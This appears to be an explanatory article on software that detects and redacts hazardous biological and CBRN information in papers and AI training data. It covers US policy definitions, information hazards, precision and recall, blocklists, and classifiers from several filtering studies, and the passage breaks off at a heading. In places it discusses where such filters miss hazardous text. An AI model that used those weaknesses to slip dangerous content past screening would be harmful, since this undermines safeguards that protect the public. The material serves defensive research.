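# Automated detection and redaction of hazardous information in scientific text

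## What counts as hazardous scientific information, and where it is screened

Automated detection of hazardous information uses software to search scientific papers, drafts and AI training data for passages that could help someone cause mass harm. Redaction removes or hides those passages and leaves the rest of the text in place. The main worry is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The software needs a standard for what to look for. For biology, the obvious source is US government policy on risky research, although officials wrote it to classify research projects and the software has to classify sentences.

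### Dual use and information hazards

*Dual-use research* is research that people do for a good purpose but whose results someone else could use to cause harm. This definition covers much of biology, since knowing how a disease spreads can help someone stop it or spread it deliberately. Yet *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) points out that scientists can do almost all biological research with minimal risk to society. Officials therefore use narrower categories.

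*Dual-use research of concern*, or DURC, is the small part of dual-use life science that official policy singles out for oversight. Under the test quoted by Pannu and colleagues, research qualifies if others could take its results and these could be "directly misapplied to pose a significant threat" to public health and safety. A *pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential*, or PEPP, is one that an experiment has made more capable of causing a pandemic. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* traces the rules on enhanced pathogens to publications in 2012 that described making a dangerous pathogen spread more easily. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) already covered written results as well as physical samples, since it aimed to limit misuse of "knowledge, information, products, or technologies".

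DURC and PEPP describe laboratory work, while the term that fits a text is *information hazard*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined it as a risk that comes from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes false information, but a program can seldom check whether the method in a paper works, so in practice it scores what a passage appears to convey. Bostrom also left open how common or serious such harms are and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. Calling a passage an information hazard is therefore not enough reason to delete it, because someone still has to judge what honest readers would lose.

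### Detail, novelty and reader

Bostrom gives the example of a burglar, who does better if he knows where a household keeps its money and when the owners will be back. To extend the example, suppose a village newsletter prints an item about house keys. "Many people hide a spare key near the door" would not help a burglar much. "The key to the blue house is under the third flowerpot, and the family is away until Sunday" is on the same topic, but it is detailed enough for a burglar to act on that evening.

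How hazardous a piece of information is depends partly on whether it is new and who reads it. Suppose a local newsletter prints that a family is away until Sunday and has left its key under the third flowerpot. The newsletter adds less risk if the family has already pinned the same note to its gate. The neighbour who waters the plants needs the same sentence that a burglar wants, while a reader on another continent cannot use it. Searching for the words "key" and "burglary" would not identify the hazard reliably, because it would flag a police leaflet on home security and miss a note that reads only "third flowerpot, back Sunday".

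In Bostrom's terms, the flowerpot sentence is a *data hazard*, where specific facts create the risk. With an *idea hazard*, a general idea can be enough for a skilled reader to work out the rest. Cutting the figures and steps from a passage may therefore make it safe for a novice to read but leave it nearly as useful to an expert. An *attention hazard* arises when somebody points to an especially potent idea or fact, even one already in print. Bostrom reasons that a would-be attacker faces a vast search among possible ways of doing harm, and a pointer shortens that search. So the common defence that something is "already in the literature" is a reason to consider a passage less hazardous, but not to consider it safe. A review article that collects and ranks scattered public facts could be more hazardous than any of the papers it draws on.

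Concealing information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom observed that clumsy suppression often backfires, and gave the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Similarly, a black bar across one line of a paper shows readers which line someone wanted to hide. This favors substitute text (new wording in place of the hazardous passage) over a visible gap.

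### The official US definitions, 2024 to 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* came out on 6 May 2024, with an effective date one year later. According to a notice from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Category 1 covered dual use research of concern (DURC), Category 2 covered research involving pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPPs), and the policy widened the range of biological agents under DURC oversight.

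According to Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy for Oversight*, a project fell into Category 1 only if it met two conditions. It had to use a listed agent or toxin, and it had to produce, or be reasonably likely to produce, an experimental outcome on a second list. The funding agency then decided whether the project belonged in the category. Category 2 depended much less on which agent was used. Pannu and colleagues note that it covered experiments capable of enhancing a pathogen's pandemic potential, whatever pathogen the researchers started from. According to University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research*, the results also had to be open to harmful use with "no, or only minor, modification", which excludes findings that would need years of further work before they could hurt anyone.

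On 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy's effective date, the White House issued Executive Order 14292. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that the order gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace that policy, and that it was unclear whether the older policies still governed research in the meantime. According to the magazine Reason (2025), the order aimed to define dangerous gain-of-function research more clearly and broadly, end funding for it in "countries of concern", and suspend current experiments until a permanent policy arrived. NIH implemented the order that June. The University of Maine's *New NIH "Dangerous Gain-of-Function" Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025) quotes the core of NIH's definition, which covers research on an agent or toxin that could cause disease "by enhancing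 its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility".

The 120 days ended on 2 September 2025, and the replacement policy came almost eleven months later. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, and the White House released it on 28 July. It replaces the 2024 policy and the oversight in the earlier policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017.

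The policy's central category is *dangerous gain-of-function research*, or DGOF. A project qualifies if it involves a biological agent; seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes; and could have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include greater harm, easier spread and resistance to treatment. Federal agencies are not allowed to fund such work. *Potential DGOF research* is work that could have one of the same outcomes, and agencies may fund it only after an independent body has reviewed it and made a recommendation. Research is considered to "have the potential" for an outcome if experts in the field would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident of it, but an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. A second category, *international research of concern*, depends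 on where and with whom scientists work, and a paper's text contains little information about this beyond the authors' affiliations.

Bostrom's term now appears in the policy's definition of significant negative societal consequences, which "could include an information hazard". Researchers who assess their own projects must also consider "informational" risks. But the policy does not define "information hazard", and such a hazard alone does not make a project DGOF, because the work must also involve a biological agent and one of the seven outcomes. The policy seems not to cover an article that only gathers dangerous facts from the library. It also excludes most purely computational research, including the design of novel biological agents on a computer, unless an entity of concern takes part. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reported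 that the government chose to have an interagency group monitor AI in biology rather than ban its use. The research the policy forbids therefore only partly overlaps with the text a careful screener would stop.

For software developers, the largest change may be the move away from lists. The policy describes itself as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, likewise explains that the older frameworks started from a limited list of pathogens, while the new one starts from the likely consequences of the research. Pannu and colleagues had already argued for such a change in the testing of biological AI models. They grant that lists set clear boundaries that are easy to follow, but note that lists lag behind technology and can give an unwarranted sense of security. Lists of whole organisms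 also deal poorly with modern biotechnology that borrows parts of organisms to confer new traits.

The drawback of the new definitions is their vagueness. According to SEJ's news digest *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the wording could complicate the rules on what the government will support. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the microbiologists' society ASM objected to broad categories that could weaken the response to outbreaks. A program can quickly look up a name on a list, but two competent biologists may disagree about whether a study carries a "substantial risk" of some outcome. A classifier, a program that assigns text to a category, can hardly be more certain than the people who labelled its examples. The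 new definitions also have no entry for DURC or PEPP. Any screening tool built around the 2024 categories now follows superseded rules, although scientists still use the terms.

Agency guidance could settle some of this, but it appears to be late. One part of the policy gives funding agencies 120 days to issue it, and another gives departments 180 days, which end in mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the day the policy was released, uses the 120-day deadline, which passed on 17 November if counted from the policy's date, or 25 November if counted from its release. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the agency's requirements as unsettled and the projects under suspicion as paused. By early December 2026, no agency was reported to have published guidance, though one may have done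 so without publicity.

### Where screening happens

Funders are the first to see a project, as a proposal, before anyone has produced a hazardous result. Under the U.S. Government's 2026 policy, a flagged proposal goes through a written assessment of risks and benefits and then outside review, and the funder may refuse to pay for the project. Researchers may also have to accept conditions on how they share information, such as alerting a journal's publisher before they submit a manuscript.

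By the time a journal receives a paper, the experiment is over and editors decide only on publication. Under the same policy, editors "could consider" a more stringent review than ordinary peer review for potential DGOF manuscripts, but are not required to. They may send a flagged manuscript to extra reviewers, ask for a passage to be cut or reworded, or reject it. Preprint servers, where scientists post papers before peer review, have less time and fewer experts for each paper. Their staff typically hold a flagged paper for a closer look before posting or declining it. Posting a hazardous paper by mistake is hard to undo because readers can copy it within minutes.

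Developers also screen AI training data for hazardous information. Pretraining data, the large body of text from which a language model first learns, may contain many millions of documents, and people can read only a tiny sample. The filtering program usually removes a flagged document or passage before training begins. The paper itself stays public, and its author never hears of the decision. The filter can only prevent the model from learning from that copy.

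Drafts written by AI systems are the newest kind of text to be screened. A hazardous passage in such a draft may not exist anywhere else yet, so a flag can stop the system, make it rewrite the passage, or send the draft to a person before anyone else sees it.

Screening software needs to be configured differently for each of these settings. A false alarm at a journal takes up about an hour of an editor's time and may delay the author by weeks. A training-data filter that wrongly drops one harmless paper does almost no damage, but one that drops most of virology could leave a model with little medical knowledge. The harm from a missed hazard also varies. If a funder overlooks a hazard, it may still be caught when the researcher submits the paper, whereas a preprint server is often the last check before the paper becomes public.

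### From a pile of documents to a decision

Most screening schemes can be described as four steps, though a particular tool may merge or skip some of them. The village newsletters are again the example, this time as an archive of 10,000 issues that a librarian wants to put online without helping burglars.

1. *Find candidate documents.* A fast, crude filter picks out issues that mention keys, locks or holidays, perhaps 400 of them.
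2. *Locate the passage.* A slower program reads those 400 and marks the sentences that matter, such as the one about the flowerpot.
3. *Rate it.* A person or a language model scores each sentence against written criteria. How exact is it? Is it still true? Could a stranger use it?
4. *Remove, replace or refer.* The librarian's software deletes the sentence, puts "a neighbour has a key" in its place, or sends a doubtful case to the librarian.

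Reading all 10,000 issues carefully would be slow and expensive, so the cheap step comes first and the expensive ones work on what is left. An issue that the first filter misses never reaches the later steps, and losses compound with each step. If each of the first three steps keeps 90% of the hazardous items that reach it, only about 73% survive to the fourth (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Later steps can also remove false alarms, so designers have reason to make the first filter generous and leave strictness to the rating.

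### The basic measures

A classifier usually gives each text a score and flags the text if the score is above a *threshold*. As an invented example, suppose the librarian tries two thresholds on 1,000 issues, of which a reader has already found 50 hazardous and 950 harmless.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous, flagged | 40 | 25 |
| Hazardous, missed | 10 | 25 |
| Harmless, flagged | 60 | 10 |
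| Harmless, passed | 890 | 940 |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| Precision | 40% | 71% |
| False positive rate | 6.3% | 1.1% |
| F1 score | 0.53 | 0.59 |

*Recall* is the share of truly hazardous items that the classifier flags: at the low threshold, 40 out of 50. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are truly hazardous, here 40 out of 100. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that the classifier wrongly flags, 60 out of 950. It can look reassuringly small while most of the flags are wrong, and the rarer the hazards, the worse this gets. The *F1 score* combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

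F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier needs both to be high to get a high F1.

The high threshold has a higher F1 score than the low one, but it misses half of the hazardous issues, while the low threshold misses a fifth. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which few people who worry about mass harm would do. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is even more misleading. The classifier is right 93% of the time at the low threshold, but a program that flagged nothing would be right 95% of the time.

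Each figure in the table also depends on a patient reader. Measuring recall, in particular, requires someone to look through items that the classifier did not flag, because the misses are among them. For research proposals, the 2026 policy similarly allows its review body to audit up to 25% of each year's negative attestations, the statements in which scientists declare that their work is not DGOF. The reader also needs a definition of "hazardous" before counting. Two readers, one applying the 2024 rules and the other the 2026 rules, could label the same papers differently and report different recall for the same program.

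## Finding hazardous documents with keyword lists and trained classifiers

A program can find candidate documents by searching for words on a list, or it can learn from labelled examples which patterns of words tend to occur in hazardous text. Keyword matching takes little computation, and anyone can see why it flagged a paper. A trained classifier takes more computation and can take context into account, but it also learns from any mistakes in its labelled examples. Large filters can combine the two by using a keyword list to select documents for a classifier to check.

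### An early test on 272 abstracts

One early classifier for dual-use papers came from Sandia National Laboratories and the University of Illinois. In *Automated Recognition of Dual Use Publications*, Caswell, Ting and colleagues (2019) wanted to reduce the number of manuscripts that experts have to read for journals and funders. Illinois supplied the titles and abstracts of 272 biomedical papers, which an expert had labelled as DURC, potential DURC or neither. The team merged the first two labels, so the classifier only had to separate papers of at least potential concern from the rest.

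The program worked entirely from word counts. It ignored word order, dropped very common words such as "the", and dropped any word that occurred in more than 70% of the abstracts. Each remaining word got a weight known as TF-IDF, for "term frequency, inverse document frequency":

tfidf(t, d, D) = tf(t, d) × idf(t, D)

Here t is a word, d is a document and D is the whole collection. The term frequency, tf, is how often t occurs in d. The inverse document frequency, idf, gets smaller as more documents contain t. It is usually log(N ÷ n), where N is the number of documents in D and n is the number that contain t.

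If "village" occurs in 500 of 1,000 of the village newsletters, its idf is log(1,000 ÷ 500), or about 0.3 with logarithms to base 10. If "flowerpot" occurs in only 10, its idf is 2. In an issue where "village" appears five times and "flowerpot" three times, their weights are 1.5 and 6, so the rarer word counts for more even though it appears less often in that issue.

Caswell and colleagues fed these weights to several learning algorithms, two of which gave the best detection. A *linear support vector classifier* multiplies each word's weight by a learned number, adds the results and flags the abstract if the total passes a cut-off. A *random forest* combines the votes of many decision trees, in this case 100 small ones that each sort the abstract with one or two yes-or-no tests. The team set both algorithms to penalize a missed paper of concern three times as heavily as a false alarm.

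To test the classifiers, the team split the abstracts into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. The project's poster, by Caswell and colleagues, reports that the models detected about 90% of the papers of concern but also raised many false alarms. In companion slides with the same title, Ting, Caswell and colleagues (2019) report a false positive rate under 30% after a further step that condensed each abstract's word weights into two numbers. With that step, the random forest detected about 93% of the papers of concern and wrongly flagged about 25% of the others. At that rate, a journal that received 1,000 harmless manuscripts would send about 250 of them to an expert.

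These figures probably overstate performance somewhat. Each round of testing used only about 54 abstracts. The slides compare four algorithms on three versions of the text and five ways of representing it, and the best result from those 60 combinations on one small dataset will be partly due to luck. The team wrote that it needed larger and more varied data.

The more interesting result was about keywords. The Illinois expert had also supplied a list of words associated with DURC, and the team tested the classifiers with and without them. These are the approximate results for the linear classifier:

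| Words available to the classifier | Papers of concern detected | Other papers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All words | 83% | 13% |
| All except the expert's keywords | 82% | 12% |
| Only the expert's keywords | 78% | 39% |

Removing the keywords made almost no difference, while relying on them alone tripled the false alarms. One reason may be that scientists in every field use many of the listed words to describe their methods or praise their results. The surrounding words carried more information about the kind of study.

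This result does not show that keywords are useless. According to the slides, the expert had used the same keywords to find DURC papers. If only the papers of concern came from that search, the test was biased in favor of the keywords, and they still did badly. But if the harmless papers also came from it, nearly all 272 abstracts would contain some of the keywords, so the keywords could hardly distinguish the two groups. It is unclear from the slides whether the harmless papers came from that search. The classifier's good results without keywords also do not prove that it had learned to recognize danger, since it may have learned to recognize a few subfields of biology in which the expert found most of the concerning papers.

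### How a word list fails

Keyword searches return irrelevant documents even on harmless subjects. *Classifying domain-specific text documents containing ambiguous keywords* describes this problem for starfish, sea urchins and their relatives. Their Latin names are specific, but their common names appear in many other contexts, so a specialist has to weed irrelevant papers out of search results from the biomedical database PubMed. The study trained classifiers to filter these results.

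Keyword queries also take a lot of time to develop and maintain, and they "run the risk of going stale", according to *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A list of dangerous things itself points readers to them, which makes it an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. Developers therefore have reason not to publish it, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check.

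In *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) collected the 20,099 PubMed abstracts that mention "gain of function", the phrase that gives the current US policy category its name. Software set aside about 14,750 that concerned human genetics and mentioned no microbe, and people reviewed the other 5,346. Only 145 appeared to be about dangerous gain-of-function research, and 59 of those were reviews, commentaries or policy papers with no original experiments. As a search term, the phrase therefore has a precision of about 0.7%, because most scientists who use it are writing about cancer or inherited disease.

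The phrase also missed most of the papers in a set that Godbold and colleagues had gathered separately. The set contained 62 papers on one kind of experiment, most of which met the official criteria for concern. Only 12 of them used the phrase in the title or abstract, a recall of about 19%. The 62 papers are not a random sample of concerning research, so recall across all such research could be quite different. Still, many scientists who do this work describe it in other words, and searching more papers would not solve that problem.

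A long list of rules works better than a single phrase, especially when the rules are used only to train a classifier. For *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (2023), Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues wrote 201 rules, each of which counted for or against a paper. For the newsletters, a rule might treat a mention of a police leaflet as a sign that the issue is probably harmless. The team combined the rules' results to label more than 900,000 papers roughly, then trained a neural network on those labels. The network could then use words that no rule mentioned, provided they tended to appear alongside words that some rule did.

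Specialists checked the network's decisions by hand, estimating its recall at 0.80 from a sample of 200 papers and its precision at 0.58 from another sample of 1,000. These figures are respectable for a classifier trained without hand-labelled data, but they don't measure how well it detects hazardous papers. Its target was any study that made a pathogen stronger or weaker, and much of that work goes into vaccines and treatments.

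### A blocklist followed by a classifier

AI training datasets are much larger than PubMed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail a filter designed to remove documents about hazardous biology from training data before a language model could learn from them. The team, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, first released the work in 2025.

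The filter targets *proxy knowledge* rather than real weapons knowledge. Proxy knowledge is less dangerous, and researchers test it in place of knowledge too dangerous to put in a public test. The examples come from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of test questions with accompanying collections of papers. One collection holds 24,453 papers containing proxy knowledge about biology, and another holds 66,360 papers on general biology.

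The first stage is a *blocklist*, a list of terms that flag a document for review or removal. The second is a trained classifier. O'Brien and colleagues built and ran both.

1. They took the 15,231 proxy papers that they had set aside for training and had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract scientific terms that seldom occur in ordinary writing.
2. They had the same model go through the terms again and keep only those that seemed relevant to biological risk when taken on their own.
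3. They dropped terms that were common across biology in general. A term stayed only if proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled papers. This left 6,178 terms.
4. They searched every training document for these terms. A document with fewer than two went straight into the training data.
5. They passed each remaining document to the classifier, which gave it a score between 0 and 1, and removed it if the score was above a threshold.

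In the newsletter example, a blocklist might contain "spare key", "flowerpot" and "away until". A recipe column with none of these terms would pass without going to the classifier, and so would a gardening column that mentions a flowerpot, because it has only one listed term. The classifier would have to distinguish a note containing "flowerpot" and "away until" from a story about a gardener who is away until spring and has left her flowerpots in the greenhouse, since both have two listed terms.

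The team used ModernBERT-Large for that job, a small language model designed for analyzing text rather than writing it, and *fine-tuned* it by continuing its training on labelled examples. ModernBERT can take in up to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so the program splits longer documents into chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

The any-chunk rule suits a search for short hazardous passages, since one bad paragraph is enough to flag a long paper. It also makes false alarms more likely in long documents. If a harmless chunk had a 1% chance of being flagged by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, a harmless document of 20 chunks would have an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰). *DETER* (2026) describes a filter for medical text that instead turns each chunk into a list of numbers, averages the lists and scores the result. Averaging keeps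 false alarms from accumulating as documents get longer, but a single paragraph in a long document then has little effect on the score.

O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to missing hazardous documents, so they set the threshold at 0.0105. The filter therefore removed a document if the classifier gave it a score equivalent to about a 1% chance or more of being hazardous. The blocklist alone would have removed 9.36% of the documents in the last phase of training, which uses higher-quality text. Adding the classifier as a second stage reduced this to 4.96%. A threshold of 0.5, the more intuitive choice, would have reduced it to 2.02%.

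### What 98% recall means

The blocklist's test scores look like this:

| Test documents | Recall | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled collections and rewritten versions of their papers | 98.0% | 58.3% | 0.73 |
| The same, plus web documents labelled by Llama | 98.2% | 44.0% | 0.61 |

A recall of 98% is desirable in a first stage, and O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the filter probably catches the vast majority of proxy documents. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the 98% figure makes it seem.

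The blocklist's terms came from papers in the same collection as the test papers. The two sets contained different papers but shared topics and style, so a high score was to be expected. The test gives no estimate of how many hazardous web pages lack the listed terms, which matters because hazardous material on the web may use plainer language. The team had Llama label only web documents that the blocklist had already flagged, so the blocklist could not miss any of them. The published figures are consistent with this. Adding about 6,640 harmless web documents to the test added about 6,640 false alarms, and the slight rise in recall matches what would happen if the blocklist also caught every hazardous web document.

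The precision figures also depend on how the team mixed the test documents. Proxy documents made up more than a third of the test set, a far larger share than on the web. A better guide is the set of roughly 75,000 flagged web documents that Llama labelled, of which it judged about 8,500 to contain proxy knowledge. If that sample is typical, the blocklist's precision on web text is around 11%, and about eight in nine of the pages it flags are harmless. The blocklist flagged 8.42% of the roughly 410 million documents in the main training set, or some 35 million.

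The classifier removes many of these false alarms, but not all. O'Brien and colleagues write that their filters "likely have high false-positive rates", and they print random examples of what the two-stage version removed, including an encyclopedia article on a college basketball tournament, a news report on oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. The basketball article mentions that the pandemic cut the tournament short, and the oil report mentions a new variant of the virus. Pandemic news was a common source of mistakes, probably because it shares so much vocabulary with virology. It is hard to see why the filter removed the programmer's question, though a threshold of about 1% allows many odd results.

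Losing some basketball articles did little harm in this case, since the models trained on the filtered text did about as well on general tests as a model trained on the unfiltered text, but the same error rate would be too high for a journal.

### The cost of reading everything

The two-stage pipeline took 0.83% as much computation as training the language model. Running the classifier on the documents used less than a third of that. Generating rewritten examples for the classifier to learn from used about half, and labeling documents with Llama used most of the rest. The blocklist search ran on ordinary processors and used so little computation that O'Brien and colleagues left it out. The full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end graphics chips.

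Running the lighter filters first saves computation whatever the subject of the documents. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a general-purpose language model, describes a similar cascade for a harmless purpose, finding factual web pages worth training on. Running the better of two classifiers over the whole collection would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. By putting lighter filters in front of it, the developers kept about 95% of the relevant documents with less than a tenth of the computation.

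That project also showed that choosing a classifier by its test score alone is risky, because classifiers with similar scores can rank documents quite differently. The developers trained a small model and one 16 times larger on the same labels. The two got similar scores, but the small model had been rejecting pages that turned out to be among the most valuable for training. In a hazard filter, two classifiers with equal F1 scores could likewise miss different dangerous documents, and the smaller one could miss the most dangerous.

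### Five ways to score a document

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, directly compares several kinds of classifier for finding text about CBRN weapons. The classifiers differ in how they score a document.

*Name matching* is the simplest method. The team compiled a list of names that call for extra caution and scored each document by dividing the number of matches by the word count. Three matches in a 600-word newsletter give a score of 0.005, and three in a 60-word note give 0.05. Dividing by length stops long documents from scoring high merely because they are long, but a short hazardous passage in a long paper then barely raises the score.

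*FastText* classifies a document using its single words and pairs of neighbouring words. During training, the program learns a short list of numbers for each word or pair. It then combines these numbers across the whole document to decide whether the document resembles the harmful or the harmless examples. Word pairs let it distinguish "spare key" from "piano key", but it cannot follow an argument from one sentence to the next.

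The *fine-tuned classifier* is a small language model trained on examples of harmful and harmless text. It resembles the second stage of O'Brien and colleagues' filter. Anthropic calls it "constitutional" because the method relies on a *constitution*, a written set of rules about which content counts as harmful.

The *prompted classifier* is a large general-purpose model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no additional training for the task. The team gave it the constitution and asked it to flag any document that broke the rules. Changing the definition of harm means rewriting a page of instructions, whereas the fine-tuned classifier would need new examples and retraining.

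*Holdout loss* is the least obvious method. A language model assigns a probability to each token in a text, given the tokens before it. *Perplexity* summarizes how badly it predicted the text:

perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ N) × Σ log p)

N is the number of tokens, p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token, and the sum runs over all N tokens. Low perplexity means the text was easy for the model to predict. Chen and colleagues made a "canary" model that specialized in harmful text. They flagged a document if its perplexity was significantly lower under the canary than under an ordinary model.

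Suppose the specialist were trained only on gardening columns. On an article about repotting geraniums, the ordinary model might have a perplexity of 20 and the specialist 8. On a football report, both might have 15. The gap on the first article marks it as gardening without anyone having to define gardening. The team made one canary by fine-tuning a model on harmful documents, and another by placing such documents in the prompt of a model without the usual safety training. Either way, the developer has to secure a model that specializes in dangerous text.

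| Method | Relative cost | F1 on synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted classifier | Very high (uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Much lower (uses a small language model) | 0.94 |
| Holdout loss | Very high (uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Below 0.94 |
| FastText | Orders of magnitude below the small model | Below 0.94 |
| Name matching | Lowest | Not scored |

Chen and colleagues did not score name matching because they had designed it to catch only some kinds of harm. The prompted classifier scored highest, but it was too expensive to run on an entire training set, so they used the fine-tuned classifier for that.

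Chen and colleagues then tried adding a second check to the fine-tuned classifier. Name matching brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents with the listed names. Adding the prompted classifier gave worse results, although it had performed best on synthetic documents. A model trained on data filtered with both classifiers did slightly better on questions about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that real web documents differ too much from the test documents, and that the nuances of a definition of harm are easier to learn from examples than to put into a prompt.

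So the difference between 0.96 and 0.94 did not help them choose a method. Even if accurate, an F1 of 0.96 on a balanced test overstates how well a classifier would work on real data, where harmful documents are rarer. If half the test documents were harmful and precision and recall were both 96%, the false positive rate would be 4%. In a collection of a million documents of which 1,000 are harmful, the same classifier would find 960 of the harmful ones and wrongly flag about 40,000 others.

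*DETER*'s medical filter, which sorts documents for an actual training corpus, performed worse, with an F1 score of 0.78 at the best threshold. When the developers needed to be surer of each flagged document, they raised the threshold, which increased precision to 0.94 but cut recall to 0.51. The classifier's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen medical document above a randomly chosen non-medical one, was still 0.98. A classifier can thus rank documents almost perfectly and still either miss half its targets or raise many false alarms, depending on the threshold. Synthetic test data may not explain the whole gap between these results and Anthropic's, because *DETER* targeted medicine and used a simpler classifier.

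Chen and colleagues also read samples of the text their filter had flagged in the real training data and found that these matched the kind of information they wanted to remove. This suggests that the filter's precision is good, but it doesn't measure recall.

### Where the labels come from

Almost every number above measures how well a program's decisions match a set of labels. The labels come from experts, other models or text written for the purpose, and each source has its own errors.

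Experts are scarce and expensive. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for the WMDP data and tests. Experts also disagree. When three specialists on Godbold and colleagues' team judged 22 papers on viruses, they split on about a third of them. Schuerger and colleagues' annotators agreed much more, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is probably because their question was easier. They judged whether a study altered what a pathogen can do, while Godbold's reviewers judged whether the work was dangerous.

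A yes-or-no label also doesn't show how hazardous a document is. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts biological content into three sets: material whose control matters for avoiding catastrophe, biomedical DURC, and related biology. The benchmark tests which requests an AI model refuses, but the same division would help a document filter, which could be strict about the first set without flagging the third.

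How experts choose documents can do more damage than their disagreements. The WMDP collections consist almost entirely of scientific papers, whereas the same knowledge on the web might turn up in a lecture, a news article or an exam. The people who assembled the general-biology papers also used keywords to exclude those on the hazardous topics. This keeps dangerous papers out of the harmless set, but it also removes the harmless papers that most resemble them. A classifier trained on the result can do well by learning to recognize a topic, without learning to tell harmful documents from harmless ones on the same topic.

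O'Brien and colleagues knew about the first of these problems and tried to correct it by adding other kinds of text. Their 198,184 training documents had this make-up:

| Source of the example | Proxy knowledge | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-selected papers and other texts | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Versions rewritten by a language model | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web documents labelled by Llama | 6,485 | 53,051 |
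| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

About two thirds of the positive examples are rewritten versions. A small Llama model turned each proxy paper into a lecture transcript, an exam and an article, and each version kept the label of the original. This assumes that the hazardous content survived the rewriting. If the model turned a detailed paper into a vague lecture, the classifier learned to treat vague lectures as hazardous and would flag too many documents. The team kept all versions of a paper together in either the training set or the test set, because a classifier trained on the lecture could recognize the article too easily.

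A model can label tens of thousands of real web pages, far more than a panel of experts would read. These pages made the training data more like the text that the filter would process in practice. However, the classifier also learns the labelling model's mistakes. If Llama flags any discussion of a pandemic as suspicious, ModernBERT will learn to do the same. A test on documents that Llama also labelled will not expose the error and may even count it as correct, since the test measures agreement with Llama. For an independent check, experts would need to relabel at least a sample of the pages.

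Fully synthetic documents, by contrast, have labels that are known in advance, because the developer asked for a harmful or a harmless text. Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the harmless test documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions from a general knowledge test. A version of the same model without the usual safety training wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. The two groups could therefore differ in tone or question style as well as in content, and a classifier could use any of these differences. Both groups also consist of neat answers to exam questions, while the web is full of half-relevant pages, bad translations and long documents with one relevant paragraph.

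Documents that mix hazardous and harmless text are a problem for any classifier that gives one label to a whole document, however good its training examples. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) measured this using medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Its document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were about medicine. Many of the documents it did not mark also contained medical tokens, since only about 23% of all documents had none.

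## Locating the hazardous passage inside a document

If a 12-page document contains one hazardous sentence, a filter that judges whole documents can either keep the sentence or delete all 12 pages. Journals can face the same choice. A paper that is mostly about a vaccine may have one paragraph of methods that worries a reviewer, and rejecting the paper means losing the vaccine results as well.

Documents in training data very often mix text that a filter should remove with text it should keep. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford found that 37% of the educational web pages they studied were more than a tenth medical, but their document classifier flagged only about half that share. A document filter that caught all these passages would also discard a great deal of unrelated text. Leaving them in is risky too, because language models can learn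 from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, a 2019 language model that learned basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents.

They therefore built a classifier that labels each token, whereas the filter O'Brien and colleagues built for text on biological threats labels whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, so the classifier had to separate it from neighbouring subjects that a model should still learn, such as general biology. A hazard filter would similarly have to separate dangerous virology from harmless material.

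### Sparse autoencoders

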